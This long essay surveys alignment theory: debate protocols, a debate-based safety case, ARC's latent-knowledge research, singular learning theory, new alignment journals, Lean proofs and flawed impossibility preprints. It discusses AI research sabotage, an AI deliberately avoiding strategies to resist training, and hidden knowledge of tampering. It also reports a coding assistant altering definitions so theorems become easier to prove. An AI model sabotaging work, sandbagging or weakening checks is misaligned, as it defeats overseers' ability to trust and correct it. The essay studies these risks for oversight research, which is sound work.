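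Irving is also cautious about the protocol he helped to design. In June 2026 he said that nobody had a good solution to obfuscated arguments, and that nobody could yet prove, even in a simplified setting, that this sort of oversight would work for a superintelligent AI. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) addresses a different practical problem, how much work human judges must do. It proves that for any problem a debate can decide, the number of queries the judge needs grows only with the logarithm of the problem's size, so a million-bit problem needs roughly twice as many queries as a thousand-bit one. This efficiency doesn't help if the honest debater can't find the mistake in an obfuscated argument.

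### From a theorem to a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) drafted one meant to show that an AI doing research inside an AI company wouldn't sabotage that research, for example by inventing results. They describe it as the first detailed sketch to rely mainly on theory about training instead of test results.

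The central argument, called an asymptotic guarantee, is that if training goes on long enough and meets certain conditions, the AI will approach a strategy that is honest nearly all the time. A theorem can support part of this argument, but researchers also have to show that the conditions hold for a real system.

| Claim | Proposed support | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Training has taught the AI to play the debate game almost as well as possible | A proof that good players of practical size exist, and signs that further training gains little | Nobody knows how to show that the AI isn't avoiding strategies that would earn more |
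| An AI that plays this well rarely gives wrong answers | A proof about the rules, and trials of human judges | No evidence yet that the relevant research questions are stable |
| The error rate stays low during use | Continued training on the AI's actual work | Doesn't work where a single mistake could be disastrous |
| A few errors can't cause a disaster | Analysis of how sabotage could happen, and a calculation of expected errors | The AI might sabotage research subtly over a long period |

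The AI might deliberately avoid successful strategies to stop training from reinforcing them. Buhl and colleagues think this is the main obstacle to the first claim, but they call that judgement "mostly a hunch". They leave the boxes for evidence and stability empty.

The last claim also needs care, because errors may not be independent. Suppose the AI takes 1,000 actions in each run, 0.1% of them are bad (an average of one per run), and it would need 20 bad actions in the same run to ruin a piece of research. If errors were independent, the chance of that would be less than one in a quintillion. But an AI that takes 20 bad actions in one run out of 20 and none in the rest has the same error rate, and it ruins the research in 5% of runs. Buhl and colleagues assume that the remaining errors could be coordinated sabotage, so the 5% figure is the relevant one. They propose further checks on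 the finished research to make sabotage harder.

They conclude that the argument is "not strong with current techniques", although they hope better techniques will help. They also acknowledge that experimental support for debate is limited. Debate has made judges more accurate when the debaters had information that the judges lacked, but so far it hasn't done so when everyone had much the same information. Irving said in 2026 that current models lose accuracy after a couple of exchanges, while people can keep a debate going for hours. The theorems therefore describe longer and better debates than today's models can manage.

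The sketch is useful because it makes this dependence on experiments explicit. If someone proves a better theorem about debate, readers can see which claim it strengthens and which remain as doubtful as before.

### The Alignment Research Center

Christiano, who had worked on debate from the start, later founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit. In 2021 he, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu published ARC's report "Eliciting Latent Knowledge", about how to make an AI reveal what it knows. They imagined an AI guarding a diamond in a vault. A thief takes the diamond and tampers with the camera so that the picture doesn't change. The AI may know that the diamond is gone, while the people watching the screen see nothing wrong.

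Engineers could train a "reporter", a program that reads the AI's internal state and answers questions about the diamond. They can train it only on cases where they know the right answer. In those cases, a reporter that says what the AI knows gives the same answers as one that says what people would believe from watching the screen. The two would give different answers after a theft too clever for people to detect, but engineers don't have correct answers to train on for such thefts.

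ARC worked on this by having one person propose a training method and another describe a situation in which it would produce the wrong reporter. For example, someone might propose penalising slow reporters, because imitating a human observer should take more computation than translating what the AI knows. An opponent can answer that the AI might store its knowledge in a form so unfamiliar that translating it takes longer. The opponent only has to show that nobody can rule this out, not that it is likely.

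These proposals and counterexamples were mostly in ordinary English, but ARC applied a standard from mathematics, under which one counterexample is enough to refute a general claim. The standard suits people who want a method that works however an AI turns out to think. It may also lead them to reject methods that would work on the systems companies build.

ARC's later research is more mathematical, though ARC is looking for something weaker than proof. A proof about everything a large neural network might do is probably infeasible. Testing is easier, but it can miss rare failures. If a network fails on one input in a billion, a million random tests have a 99.9% chance of missing every failure.

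A heuristic argument estimates the answer from the network's structure. Suppose the network fails only when three conditions hold at once, and tests show that each holds for one input in a thousand. If nobody knows of a connection between them, it is reasonable to treat them as independent and estimate the chance of failure at one in a billion. If someone then notices that two of the conditions always occur together, the estimate rises to one in a million. New information can overturn a heuristic argument in this way, but not a correct proof. ARC wants formal rules for making and revising such estimates, a project that Christiano, Eric Neyman and Xu set out in 2022.

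In a 2024 experiment, Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton compared ways of estimating how often small language models produce very rare outputs. Methods that searched for inputs likely to cause the output did best. Methods that extrapolated from a model's internal activity, which are closer to ARC's idea, did worse but still beat ordinary random testing.

In 2025, Neyman stated a more theoretical goal as a conjecture about circuits that scramble strings of bits reversibly. About a million 30-bit strings end in ten zeros. A random circuit turns roughly one in 1,024 of these, or about a thousand, into an output that also ends in ten zeros. A circuit that did this for none of them would be an astonishing coincidence unless its structure explained why. The conjecture is that every circuit with this property, of any size, has a fairly short explanation that a fast algorithm can check, and that at most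 about 1% of random circuits have any purported explanation that the algorithm would accept.

If Neyman's conjecture is false, ARC's broader hope may fail, because some striking facts about a computation might have no usable explanation. Even a proof of the conjecture wouldn't tell engineers how to find the explanation for a particular network. Resolution, a nonprofit that researchers from AISI and the research group Timaeus announced in June 2026, hopes that complexity theorists elsewhere will settle some of the conjectures from research on heuristic arguments, and it reports that ARC is expanding.

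### Mathematics tested on trained networks

Timaeus works on singular learning theory, which is based on mathematics by the statistician Sumio Watanabe. In her interview with Petillo, Kosoy said approvingly that people in this area were "much more interfaced with experimental work" than she or MIRI was.

The theory starts from the fact that very different settings of a neural network's weights can produce the same behaviour. For example, if a tiny network multiplies its input by one weight and then by another, and the right output is always zero, the network is correct whenever either weight is zero. It therefore has infinitely many correct settings, whereas an ordinary statistical model with two parameters would usually have only one.

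The learning coefficient, λ, measures how quickly the set of good settings shrinks as the largest acceptable error, ε, gets smaller. The size of that set is roughly proportional to ε^λ. Suppose someone picks both weights of the tiny network at random between −1 and 1, and the error is the square of their product. About 33% of choices have an error below 0.01, and 5.6% have an error below 0.0001. If the error is instead the sum of the two squares, as it might be in an ordinary model, those figures are 0.8% and 0.008%. The network has a λ of 1/2 and the ordinary model has a λ of 1, so the network is simpler by this measure, although both have two parameters.

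Watanabe proved that λ influences which solution an ideal statistical learner favours. After n examples, the learner favours the solution with the lowest value of roughly n × L + λ × log n, where L is the solution's average error per example. Suppose a simple solution has a λ of 5, and a more complicated one has a λ of 25 but an average error that is lower by 0.01. The learner favours the simple solution for about the first 20,000 examples, then switches to the complicated one. The switch can be abrupt even though the data arrive steadily, which is the kind of phase transition Kosoy had warned about.

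Engineers don't train networks with Watanabe's ideal learner, so researchers have to test whether λ is informative about real training. In 2024 Jesse Hoogland and colleagues trained a language model with about 3 million parameters and repeatedly estimated a local version of λ, which describes the settings close to the network's current ones. Changes in this estimate divided training into five stages. In the early stages the model learned which words tend to follow one another, then common phrases. Later it learned to continue a pattern that had appeared earlier in the same text.

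This is good evidence that the quantity tracks something about learning, at least in a small model. Predicting a dangerous change before it happens is harder. AISI lists as an open question whether such measurements can predict when a model becomes more capable or less honest. Resolution suggests that singular learning theory might identify the moments when engineers can best influence a model, but that people would need other methods, such as debate, to decide what behaviour to encourage.

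### What a funder asks of theorists

The Alignment Project, AISI's £30 million grant programme, asks for help with all these subjects. It asks learning theorists for guarantees about agents that can run on the hardware companies use for their largest models, rather than proofs about "theoretical proxies" such as Solomonoff induction. It cites Kosoy's work as one place to look for a more practical set of hypotheses. A regret bound for an agent that nobody can run wouldn't meet this request, though it might be publishable at COLT.

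Other items on the list combine theory and experiment. One hypothesis is that giving debaters more rules of logical consistency leaves fewer ways to argue for a falsehood, while ruling out relatively few true arguments. AISI asks applicants to formalise this hypothesis and test it. It also wants researchers to list the common engineering practices that existing theory ignores, and either explain them or give good reason to think they don't matter. This work could be valuable even if it doesn't produce a new theorem.

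AISI wants some purely mathematical results, including impossibility results and limits on how quickly a model can forget its safety training when engineers train it further. It judges their importance by what people would learn from them about training or using AI, so a difficult proof about an unrealistic learner would be less useful than a simple proof that changed how engineers trained a model.

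The programme also tries to attract people who are new to alignment. *Bringing More Expertise to Bear on Alignment*, an account of a talk Irving gave in October 2025, describes two possibilities. Alignment may be a security problem, in which people have to defend against an AI working against them, or it may be more like navigation, in which they have to steer training towards one of the places where good behaviour is stable. Irving said nobody knows which is right. The answer affects which theorems are worth having, because defending against an opponent calls for worst-case guarantees, while a theory of typical behaviour may be more useful for steering training.

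Irving has since left AISI to help found Resolution, which hopes to raise an initial $100 million to $150 million. Its founders wrote that "a proof is worth a thousand experiments", but they expect their proofs to be about simplified models, so an experiment could always add confidence. They aim to prove guarantees under stated assumptions about training and then move real training as close to those assumptions as they can, rather than to prove that neural networks are safe.

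Irving told 80,000 Hours that the large AI companies do hardly any theory. He thought this was because they had learned from decades of machine learning that experiments work, and he accepted that they might be right. One of AISI's questions for theorists is how large the adjustments at each step of training should be to guarantee that honesty ends up as the best strategy. The companies could use the answer directly if they adopted debate.

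## What do the venues built for alignment theory accept?

Irving also advises the Alignment Journal, one of two venues that researchers have set up mainly for alignment theory. The other is the Proceedings of ILIAD, which publishes papers from a series of conferences in Berkeley. Riedel, a scientist at NTT Research, helped start both. Both are so new that readers can learn more from their written standards than from the papers they have published.

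### A gap between the forums and academia

*Announcing ILIAD* (2024) listed agent foundations and singular learning theory among the first conference's topics, and Vanessa Kosoy among its speakers. About 120 people came. The third conference took place in August 2026. Its call for applications, *Announcing* (2026), still described the series as having "a mathematical focus".

In *Proceedings of ILIAD* (2025), the organisers said they wanted a journal because conceptual, mathematically abstract and long-term alignment research still had no suitable academic journal or conference. Much early alignment work had come from MIRI and the forums. By 2025 far more was coming from machine-learning conferences and companies, but the organisers thought it leaned heavily towards near-term problems that researchers could study by experiment. They accepted that this was partly for good reasons, since researchers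 now had capable models to test.

They therefore put theorems and conceptual essays on the same side, as two kinds of work that machine-learning reviewers tend not to want.

The organisers also listed complaints they had heard the two communities make about each other. Some academics considered alignment work "sloppy or unsophisticated" and said its writers reinvented old ideas, ignored earlier research and didn't answer their strongest critics. Some alignment researchers found academia unbearably slow and too concerned with credentials, and said academics avoided the hard problems and were reluctant to criticise misleading work in public. The organisers saw substantial truth in many of these criticisms. None of the complaints is specifically about a lack of proofs, though the list is only the organisers' impression and isn't based on a survey.

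### The first nine papers

The first issue of the Proceedings contained nine workshop papers and came out more than eight months after the conference. The organisers called the delay "silly" and thought two months should be the limit. They had asked everyone who submitted a paper to review two others, assigned at random, so people often reviewed work outside their expertise. Applying a consistent standard was also harder than they had expected. They had worried most about getting too few submissions, but enough arrived, and they judged the overall quality to be good.

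A forerunner of Abram Demski's ODYSSEY paper on agents that trust themselves seems to come from this issue. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) asked when an agent that could rewrite itself would not want to, and studied two versions of Wei Dai's updateless decision theory.

In the first version, which Dai proposed in 2009, the agent picks the best action for its current situation. A year later Dai noticed that such an agent can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose someone asks it to press a red or a green button, erases its memory of the choice, tells it that this is the second time, and asks again. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times and nothing otherwise. If it gives itself a 30% chance of pressing green the other time, green is worth $3 on average and red $3.50, so it presses red. It reasons the same way both times and earns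 $5 instead of $10. In Dai's second version, the agent chooses its whole plan at once, so it presses green twice.

Demski and colleagues proved in a few lines that an agent of the second kind never strictly prefers a plan in which it rewrites itself, as long as its reward depends only on its behavior. They called the result "not very satisfying", because an agent that settles everything in a single calculation never has to trust a later decision. They proved a similar theorem about the first kind by assuming that it has no coordination problems, an assumption they described as "bold and unjustifiable". They then looked for more realistic assumptions, and presented all their results as "mathematical sketches".

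Reviewers at a learning-theory conference might well have found these proofs too easy. The few people who work on the question can still use them, because each unsatisfying result shows more precisely what a good theorem would have to assume. Demski tried again in his ODYSSEY paper because he thought the earlier results relied on overly strong assumptions.

### Paying reviewers and publishing their advice

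For the 2025 round, attached to the ODYSSEY conference, the organisers again aimed to finish reviewing within two months. They planned to post submissions publicly during review and to accept useful unsolicited reviews. Authors could submit in any format, including Microsoft Word, and would get help with typesetting after acceptance. This could have saved work for forum authors who had spent days turning a post into a paper.

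The organisers also offered to pay reviewers about $200 for a useful review and $400 for an excellent one, whether or not the reviewer liked the paper. One reviewer of each accepted paper could earn another $100 by writing a "reviewer abstract" to appear beside the authors' own. The Alignment Journal's founders estimated the total cost at about $850 a paper, based on an average of 2.5 reviews.

A reviewer abstract is meant to tell readers what they would most want to know before starting the paper. The instructions ask for 150 to 500 words and tell reviewers to describe a paper's deficiencies instead of calling it weak. These abstracts are particularly useful for formal results, because a reviewer who has checked a proof knows which assumptions it needs and can warn readers about them. Daniel Herrmann, for example, warned that Demski's framework assumes that separate instances of an agent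 can recognise one another and coordinate. A similar note about optimal policies would have helped readers of the power-seeking theorem.

Authors don't have to endorse the reviewer abstract. Under the journal's plans, if they can't persuade the reviewer or the editor to change it, they can accept it or withdraw the paper. The organisers had worried that this would cause conflict, but there was very little at ODYSSEY. Reviewers sent their first reports promptly but were slower to answer authors after the conference. This might mean payment should depend on the whole exchange, or only that reviewers work faster before a deadline. By April 2026 the organisers hadn't issued the payments or asked the reviewers what they thought of them, so it wasn't known whether payment had improved the reviews.

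The journal's founders proposed to pay more, probably $500 to $2,000 per review. They gave an example of a possible formula:

- $100, plus $20 for each page outside the appendices
- double that amount for an excellent review
- $100 for each week before a four-week deadline
- $300 for writing the reviewer abstract

A satisfactory review of a 20-page paper finished a week early would earn $600. An excellent review finished two weeks early and followed by the reviewer abstract would earn $1,500. The founders thought an average of about $3,000 per paper was reasonable, because a typical research paper in the United States costs $50,000 to $200,000 to produce.

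This formula doesn't count appendix pages, where authors often put long proofs. A reviewer would get the same basic fee, $340, for a 12-page essay as for a 12-page paper with 40 more pages of proofs. Reviewers would have little financial reason to read the proofs, unless the editor counted doing so towards an excellent review. But the founders said that pay could also depend on difficulty, and that they might adjust the page count for papers with long appendices. They expected to revise the scheme, and to drop it if it had bad effects.

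### Claims that outlast a model

Under the scope that the Alignment Journal published in 2026, each submission should make a claim that would still be significant without any particular model, dataset or benchmark. A finding that a new training technique makes one language model lie less often would not be enough by itself, because it is only about that model. If the researchers also show that the technique works whenever certain conditions hold, they have a claim that doesn't depend on the model, and the model serves as a test of it.

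The journal's five examples of suitable contributions are a theorem, an impossibility result, a formal framework, a protocol with an analysed guarantee, and "a conceptual argument precise enough to be wrong". The debate protocols that Irving and his colleagues designed would be examples of the fourth. The journal also welcomes experiments that support or challenge such a claim.

Only the last of these examples clearly describes an essay, so the list does favour formal work. But the journal excludes much more of what machine-learning conferences publish. Its editors will reject without review any paper that mainly presents a benchmark or dataset. They will also reject training techniques justified mainly by performance, attacks and defences that don't engage with theory, and tests of models' abilities or tendencies that offer no theoretical or conceptual advance. A paper that reports findings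 about a model's internals needs a formal claim about what such findings can establish.

The list of topics does include "rigorous empirical studies of misalignment in frontier AI systems". A careful study of one company's latest model might fit that description and still fail the deletion test. To pass, it would presumably have to explain what people should expect of other models too.

The journal also wants more negative results, including counterexamples, refutations of published work and attempts at formalisation that failed for a reason the author can explain. The last kind is unusual and could be valuable. Luke Muehlhauser warned in 2013 that people leave things out when they turn philosophy into mathematics, but a researcher who discovers such an omission usually has no theorem to publish.

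A submission that fits the scope still has to meet three criteria:

- Correctness means that proofs are right, arguments are sound and serious caveats are prominent, if necessary in the abstract.
- Insight means that the paper improves people's understanding of intelligent systems, and a better benchmark score doesn't generally count.
- Value means that, for at least some alignment researchers, the paper is the most valuable thing they could read now.

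A correct theorem could fail the second or third of these. For example, the editors would have to decide whether Cohen and Hutter's theorem about a pessimistic agent was the best available reading for anyone in the field. They wouldn't necessarily insist on novelty, so a paper that explained the result clearly to more people could also qualify.

### Which essays could pass

Dai's first version of updateless decision theory was precise enough to be shown wrong. It specified what an agent should do in a given situation, so people could look for a situation where that was a bad idea, and Dai found one. Arbital's objection to the off-switch game can be tested in a similar way. The objection is that a robot able to learn human preferences by other means will prefer to stay on, so a critic can try to describe a robot of that kind that wouldn't.

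*Risks from Learned Optimization* is a harder case because its warning that a trained system might pursue the wrong goal doesn't depend on any particular model, but its definition of a mesa-optimiser is hard to apply to a large network. A strict reviewer could have demanded a better definition first, which would have delayed one of the field's most influential ideas.

The editors will also decline without review "agenda and position essays lacking a strong technical or conceptual contribution". Kosoy's *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* would probably meet this standard, because it contains definitions, the password example and several conjectures, one of which was precise enough to be shown false. Yudkowsky's view that most alignment research is fake or pointless would need a lot of work before anyone could refute it.

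The journal requires every submission to be on one of five preprint servers, including arXiv and PhilPapers, before it is reviewed. This is another obstacle for essayists, because under arXiv's 2025 rule a computer science position paper may need review before it can be posted. The journal allows exceptions for papers that the appropriate server won't take, but authors have to explain why they need one.

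Even with clear rules, editors and reviewers have more discretion over essays than over proofs. Mathematicians usually come to agree on whether a proof works, but competent readers can disagree about whether a conceptual argument is sound, so an essay's acceptance depends more on who judges it.

### The people who decide

The journal began with eight senior editors, who control its scholarly decisions. They include Kosoy, Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who worked on the off-switch game, and Daniel Murfet, a mathematician who is head of research at Timaeus. Also among them are Benjamin Van Roy, who works on reinforcement learning, Andrew Saxe, who works on the theory of deep learning, and Tim Rudner, who works on probabilistic machine learning. In April, Murfet had also helped Riedel, MacKinlay and colleagues draft the proposed policies in *An Alignment Journal*.

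These editors are well qualified to judge mathematics, and several have their own research programmes to advance. The journal acknowledges that its board's expertise influences the topics it covers. Its topic list includes moral philosophy and metaethics, but nearly all the other topics are mathematical or statistical. The seven advisers, who don't normally handle papers, include Paul Christiano; Vincent Conitzer, a game theorist who co-wrote a book on moral AI; and Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in 2026.

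A senior editor can run a paper's review or recruit someone else to do it. Until the journal adopts formal governance rules, the whole senior board decides policy and acceptances by consensus. If consensus means everyone has to agree, a single editor could block an essay because they distrust informal arguments, or a theorem because they distrust its mathematical framework.

Kosoy has needed an essay to explain her own programme, so her presence among the editors doesn't necessarily put essays at a disadvantage. A more obvious difficulty is that she is a leading expert on infra-Bayesianism. If a critic submitted a refutation of it, she would be both the editor best able to judge the paper and the one with the most at stake. Similar problems are likely in any small field. In April the founders were still working out a policy on conflicts of interest. They have since arranged for advisers who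 agree to act as ombudsmen to hear complaints against the editors.

### A request for speculative philosophy

When the founders first announced the journal, a commenter asked whether it would accept very abstract and speculative philosophy. The commenter thought most key questions in alignment were philosophical, because nobody yet had the basic concepts or data to answer them. The commenter argued that an essay on such a question might make progress on something important while being unclear even to its author, and that it might have to depart from what the community already accepted as real or important. The commenter admitted that such work would be especially hard to review.

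Riedel replied that the journal could do well only in fields where it had a good editor. He also thought it "a bit perilous" for a new journal in a technical field to publish work from fields with less objective criteria, especially since people disagree about what counts as alignment. "Even a slight perception of softness could hurt us in the beginning," he wrote. He acknowledged that the importance of a result is subjective even in pure mathematics, but said people don't necessarily see it that way. Some philosophy, such as formal logic, has fairly objective standards, though he guessed correctly that the commenter meant something else.

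His worry makes sense given the complaints the ILIAD organisers had reported. If academics already suspect alignment researchers of sloppiness, a few vague essays in the first issues could discourage the mathematicians the journal needs as authors and reviewers. But this is an argument about the journal's reputation, like some of MIRI's reasons for choosing mathematics in 2013. It isn't evidence that people learn less from speculative essays.

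But Riedel also wrote that there was no point in starting a journal that excluded "the sort of work that actually matters". He suggested that separate mathematical, empirical and philosophical sections might help, although he thought they would be hard to get right in a new journal. He also asked whether reviewers could improve this kind of work, and whether acceptance could become a useful sign of its quality. He said that anyone who wanted more philosophy in the journal could help by compiling a list of papers that deserved a place there.

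The commenter named Yudkowsky's paper on timeless decision theory, the predecessor of Dai's theory. It is a strong example because Demski was still proving theorems about ideas from this line of work in 2025. The commenter also named some more exploratory essays about agency and values, but conceded that they probably couldn't be published in a journal, and that one might end up a fifth as long by the time it was a good paper. On that evidence, some of the philosophy the commenter wanted could pass review after a lot of rewriting, and the rest would have to stay on the forums while the writers worked out what they meant.

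The organisers of the Proceedings had been more relaxed in 2025. When someone asked about papers that combined game theory with the physics of networks, applied agent foundations to whole societies, or simply collected the many definitions of "agent", they were happy to consider all three. They asked whether a topic was worth studying and whether any other venue could review it substantially better. If nobody else would review a worthwhile paper, they preferred an imperfect review to none, and the reviewers could use a reviewer abstract to tell readers how unsure they were.

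By that test, there is a good case for accepting speculative philosophy, since few other venues would review it. Accepting it was less risky for the Proceedings, because its authors remained free to publish the same work elsewhere. But the journal's version is meant to be the permanent one, and its editors have to persuade outsiders that acceptance is a sign of quality.

Nobody can yet check how the editors apply these standards, because as of 7 October 2026 the Alignment Journal doesn't appear to have announced any accepted papers. At launch it was inviting selected authors to submit and planned to open to everyone "sometime in October", but it doesn't appear to have announced that opening either. The three ODYSSEY papers whose reviewer abstracts it has published all contain mathematics, but its founders said they didn't choose these papers to represent the journal's scope or criteria. The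 first papers it accepts may not be typical either, if they come from invited authors.

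## What does a theorem certify when AI systems can write proofs?

The Alignment Journal is opening just as AI systems have become good at writing proofs. Until recently, readers could infer from a published theorem that the statement followed from its assumptions and that a skilled person had thought it worth months of work. The second inference was never very safe, but the effort did discourage work that nobody cared about. Software can make readers much surer of the first inference, but when AI systems can write proofs, the existence of a proof no longer suggests that anyone thought the statement important.

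On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model. Many come with proofs in Lean, a proof assistant that checks every step of a proof written in a formal language. According to the technology news site The Next Web, OpenAI said the results without such proofs could contain errors. By 7 October outside mathematicians had had only a day to examine the manuscripts.

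People had been using AI to write formal proofs for some time. In the talk *Lean*, de Moura (2026), the software's chief architect, said that two mathematicians had settled a problem with a $1,000 prize from Paul Erdős, and that they had ChatGPT write the proof in Lean. In *Formalizing Mathematics at Scale*, Rammal, Patel and colleagues (2026) at Meta used thousands of AI agents to translate 26 textbooks into definitions and proofs that Lean can check.

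### What the software checks

Lean sends every proof to a small program, the kernel, which accepts a step only if the rules of logic allow it. People can also export a proof and check it with independent software. Who wrote the proof doesn't matter, because a kernel that works correctly would reject an invalid step even from an AI trying to deceive its users.

Lean's kernel doesn't check whether a theorem means what its readers think it means. Suppose someone defines a system as safe if its log records no harmful action, and an AI proves that a particular system is safe. The proof may work only because the system never writes to its log. Lean would accept the proof because the conclusion follows from the definition.

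Meta's researchers had the same difficulty translating textbooks into code. In slides published by Groupe Calcul (2026), a French scientific computing network, they count a translation as successful only if the code compiles and faithfully represents the textbook's statement. The kernel checks that the code compiles, but an expert or another language model has to judge whether it is faithful. People also formalise statements wrongly, and Reservoir's *Formal Conjectures*, the page for Google DeepMind's collection of open problems in Lean, invites readers to correct such errors.

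The Manifund proposal *Formalizing mathematical AI safety research in Lean* reports a more worrying case. Its author had seen Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, occasionally change a definition to make a theorem easier to prove, and wrote that just having Lean somewhere in a pipeline does not protect against "slop".

The proposal addresses this by keeping the definitions and the theorem in one file and the AI's proof in another. A program confirms that the AI has proved the original theorem and not an easier one. The first file also contains sanity checks, which readers inspect along with the definitions. For the definition of safety above, a useful check would be a proof that a system known to be harmful does not meet it. A harmful system that keeps no log would meet the definition, so the author would see that the definition was wrong.

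This arrangement saves the most work when the statement is short and the proof is long. A theorem about whole numbers may fit on one line, but a theorem about a safe AI system needs definitions of harm, the system and its surroundings, and somebody has to read them all. The Manifund proposal suggests testing how well people spot deliberately misleading definitions.

### An invitation to mathematicians

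In September 2026 the mathematician Lionel Levine asked his colleagues to consider which theorems are worth the effort. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026) lists eight open problems for them, sorted by mathematical field, that require no experience in AI safety.

The first concerns programs that can read each other's code. They play a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. A program called FairBot cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate. When it plays against a copy of itself, each copy seems to be waiting for the other.

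Löb's theorem, which was an obstacle for MIRI's self-modifying AI, solves the problem here. Under the theorem, a proof system that can prove "if S is provable, then S is true" can also prove S. Let S be the statement that both copies cooperate. If S is provable, each copy will find the proof and cooperate, which makes S true. The proof system can verify this reasoning, so by Löb's theorem it can prove S, and both copies cooperate.

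A real program can't search forever. Andrew Critch published a version in 2019 for programs that consider only proofs up to a certain length, and showed that two copies cooperate if the limit is high enough. Levine asks how high the limit has to be, which determines how much searching a program needs to do.

Another problem comes from a video game experiment in which researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to move right instead of going to the coin. Levine reduces the game to one dimension, supposes that the coin is somewhere else in a small fraction of the training games, and asks how likely a simple neural network is to learn the wrong rule. Mathematicians can answer this for linear rules, where the result depends on how the designer encodes the inputs, but not yet for a network only two neurons wide.

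Levine directs readers to the AI Safety Formalization Atlas, which Mario Brčić maintains. It collects Lean proofs of results relevant to AI safety and includes verdicts on submitted solutions to Levine's problems. A Lean proof could establish that a solution to the coin problem is correct, but Lean can't check the modelling assumption that a tiny network playing a one-dimensional game is a good guide to a large language model.

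AI systems also helped choose the problems. One night in July 2026, while Lionel Levine slept, Claude Fable wrote about 200 pages of them. Levine had GPT-5.6 Sol check whether each was still unsolved, precisely stated and plausibly relevant to safety, and started a public collection with those that passed. His announcement describes more than 100 pages of problems, organised into eight research agendas.

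During this check, Sol found a gap that referees had missed in Critch's proof, which the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* had published seven years earlier. Sol suggested a repair, Critch corrected one of the theorem's hypotheses, and other researchers have since proved a version in Lean, using a proof system designed for the purpose. Levine's first problem still includes making the argument work in a standard proof system.

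### Two claims that alignment is impossible

Brčić's earlier survey with Roman Yampolskiy, *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021), explains that an impossibility theorem shows that a problem can't be solved "as described in the claim". Drawing a practical conclusion therefore requires comparing the problem described with the one people face. Two preprints by Jasper Yao show why that comparison matters.

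*The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) presents five "pillars of impossibility". Yao acknowledges that language models helped develop the proofs and says a Lean check is in progress. In the acknowledgement, Yao doesn't say which parts the models contributed, but the proofs have to be judged on their steps in any case.

A central theorem concerns networks built from ReLUs, a common and simple kind of artificial neuron. According to the theorem, the settings that make such a network robustly safe have measure zero. A line drawn on a square has measure zero because it has no area, so a dart thrown at random has no chance of hitting it. If the theorem were true, nobody could find a robustly safe network by choosing its settings at random.

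The proof defines a network's safety margin as the distance from its inputs to the nearest point where its behaviour changes. Yao argues that an arbitrarily small change to any safe network's settings can push this margin below the required level, but that is false when the margin is larger than required. Suppose all inputs lie between 0 and 1, and a system misbehaves only on inputs above a threshold that training can adjust. If the threshold is 3, the margin is 2. If the required margin is 1, any threshold of 2 or more is safe, so a tiny change to a threshold of 3 leaves the system safe.

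According to the proof itself, the margin varies continuously with the settings, so every network that exceeds the required margin is surrounded by other safe networks, which together have positive measure. The theorem is therefore wrong if even one network exceeds the required margin.

Yao also claims that, under general conditions, such results carry over to systems that may make some errors. The proof reverses the relation between two groups at the crucial step. Every system with an error rate of at most 1% also has an error rate of at most 5%, but the proof relies on the reverse. An experiment in the same paper is also evidence against the claim. Yao sampled 50,000 simple policies at random and found that 186 of them (0.372%) had a hazard probability below 1%. If such policies had measure zero, the expected number would be zero.

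According to another theorem, training will almost never reach the safe settings. One of its assumptions is that training which starts outside those settings almost never enters them, which leaves very little to prove. Lean would still accept the proof. The university lecture *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean* teaches students a command that lists the axioms behind a result, so they can tell a proved theorem from one that depends on extra assumptions. The command would list this assumption if the author had entered it as an axiom, but a person would still have to decide whether it was reasonable. Yao defends the assumption by saying that a typical path misses a very thin target. But engineers don't train networks along typical paths, and other paths can reach such a target, just as a ball rolling into a bowl settles at the lowest point even though that point has no area.

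The paper's theorem about checking safety is much better. Yao shows how to turn any logical formula into a system that is safe exactly when the formula is always true. A fast method for checking the safety of every system would therefore also identify which formulas are always true, and most computer scientists believe that no fast method can do that. The argument takes a standard form and appears to be correct.

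But engineers only need to check the system they have built, not every possible system, and they can design theirs to make checking easier. Yao defends worst-case analysis on the grounds that a capable AI might seek out the rare situations in which it fails. That is a good reason to require a system to be safe on every input, but not to require a checker that can handle every system.

Yao's opening argument is informal and easier to assess than the theorems. Yao says that people use machine learning because they can't write down all the rules for a task, yet teaching an AI to be safe would take examples that cover every rule completely. But learners generalise. A child can learn to recognise cats without seeing every cat. Yao could reply that this isn't reliable enough when one mistake may be disastrous. That would be a reasonable point about risk, but it wouldn't show a logical contradiction.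 The theorems are supposed to confirm the contradiction, but they make the case look stronger than it is. Lipton and Steinhardt warned that mathematics can have this effect on a nearby informal argument.

The paper also reaches two different conclusions. Early on, it calls perfect safety through machine learning "logically impossible", but later it says "This is not a declaration of impossibility" and suggests looking for systems that are safe by construction. In its references, the paper gives the wrong first name, volume and page numbers for Brcic and Yampolskiy's survey, and lists a different survey under the same volume, issue and pages.

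The main theorem in Yao's *On the Mathematical Impossibility of Safe Universal Approximators* (2025) is that catastrophic failures are inevitable in any universal approximator that is useful for real-world tasks. A universal approximator is a type of network that, if large enough, can approximate any continuous function as closely as anyone likes.

Yao concludes that useful networks must change their output wildly after a tiny change in the input, because these networks can imitate functions that do so. But being able to imitate such functions doesn't mean that every useful network behaves like them. Polynomials can approximate any continuous function on a closed interval, including very jagged ones, yet y = x is a polynomial and its graph is a straight line.

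Yao gets from "can" to "must" by taking adversarial examples as proof that real tasks require unstable behaviour. Adversarial examples are inputs that someone has altered very slightly to make a network fail. But if someone alters a picture of a cat so slightly that people can't see the difference, the right answer is still "cat", so the task didn't require the network to change its answer.

Yao also calculates how complex a network can be before it becomes unsafe, where complexity is roughly the number of neurons. For two-dimensional inputs, the limit is about 0.00003. A network with one neuron would be about 35,000 times too complex, and the formula implies that nearly every input to it is catastrophic. But a single ReLU neuron changes its behaviour along only one line. In a disc of radius 1, at most about 0.13% of points are within 0.001 of that line, and even there the neuron's output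 changes slope but doesn't jump. Yao states the formula for very large networks but uses it to calculate this tiny limit.

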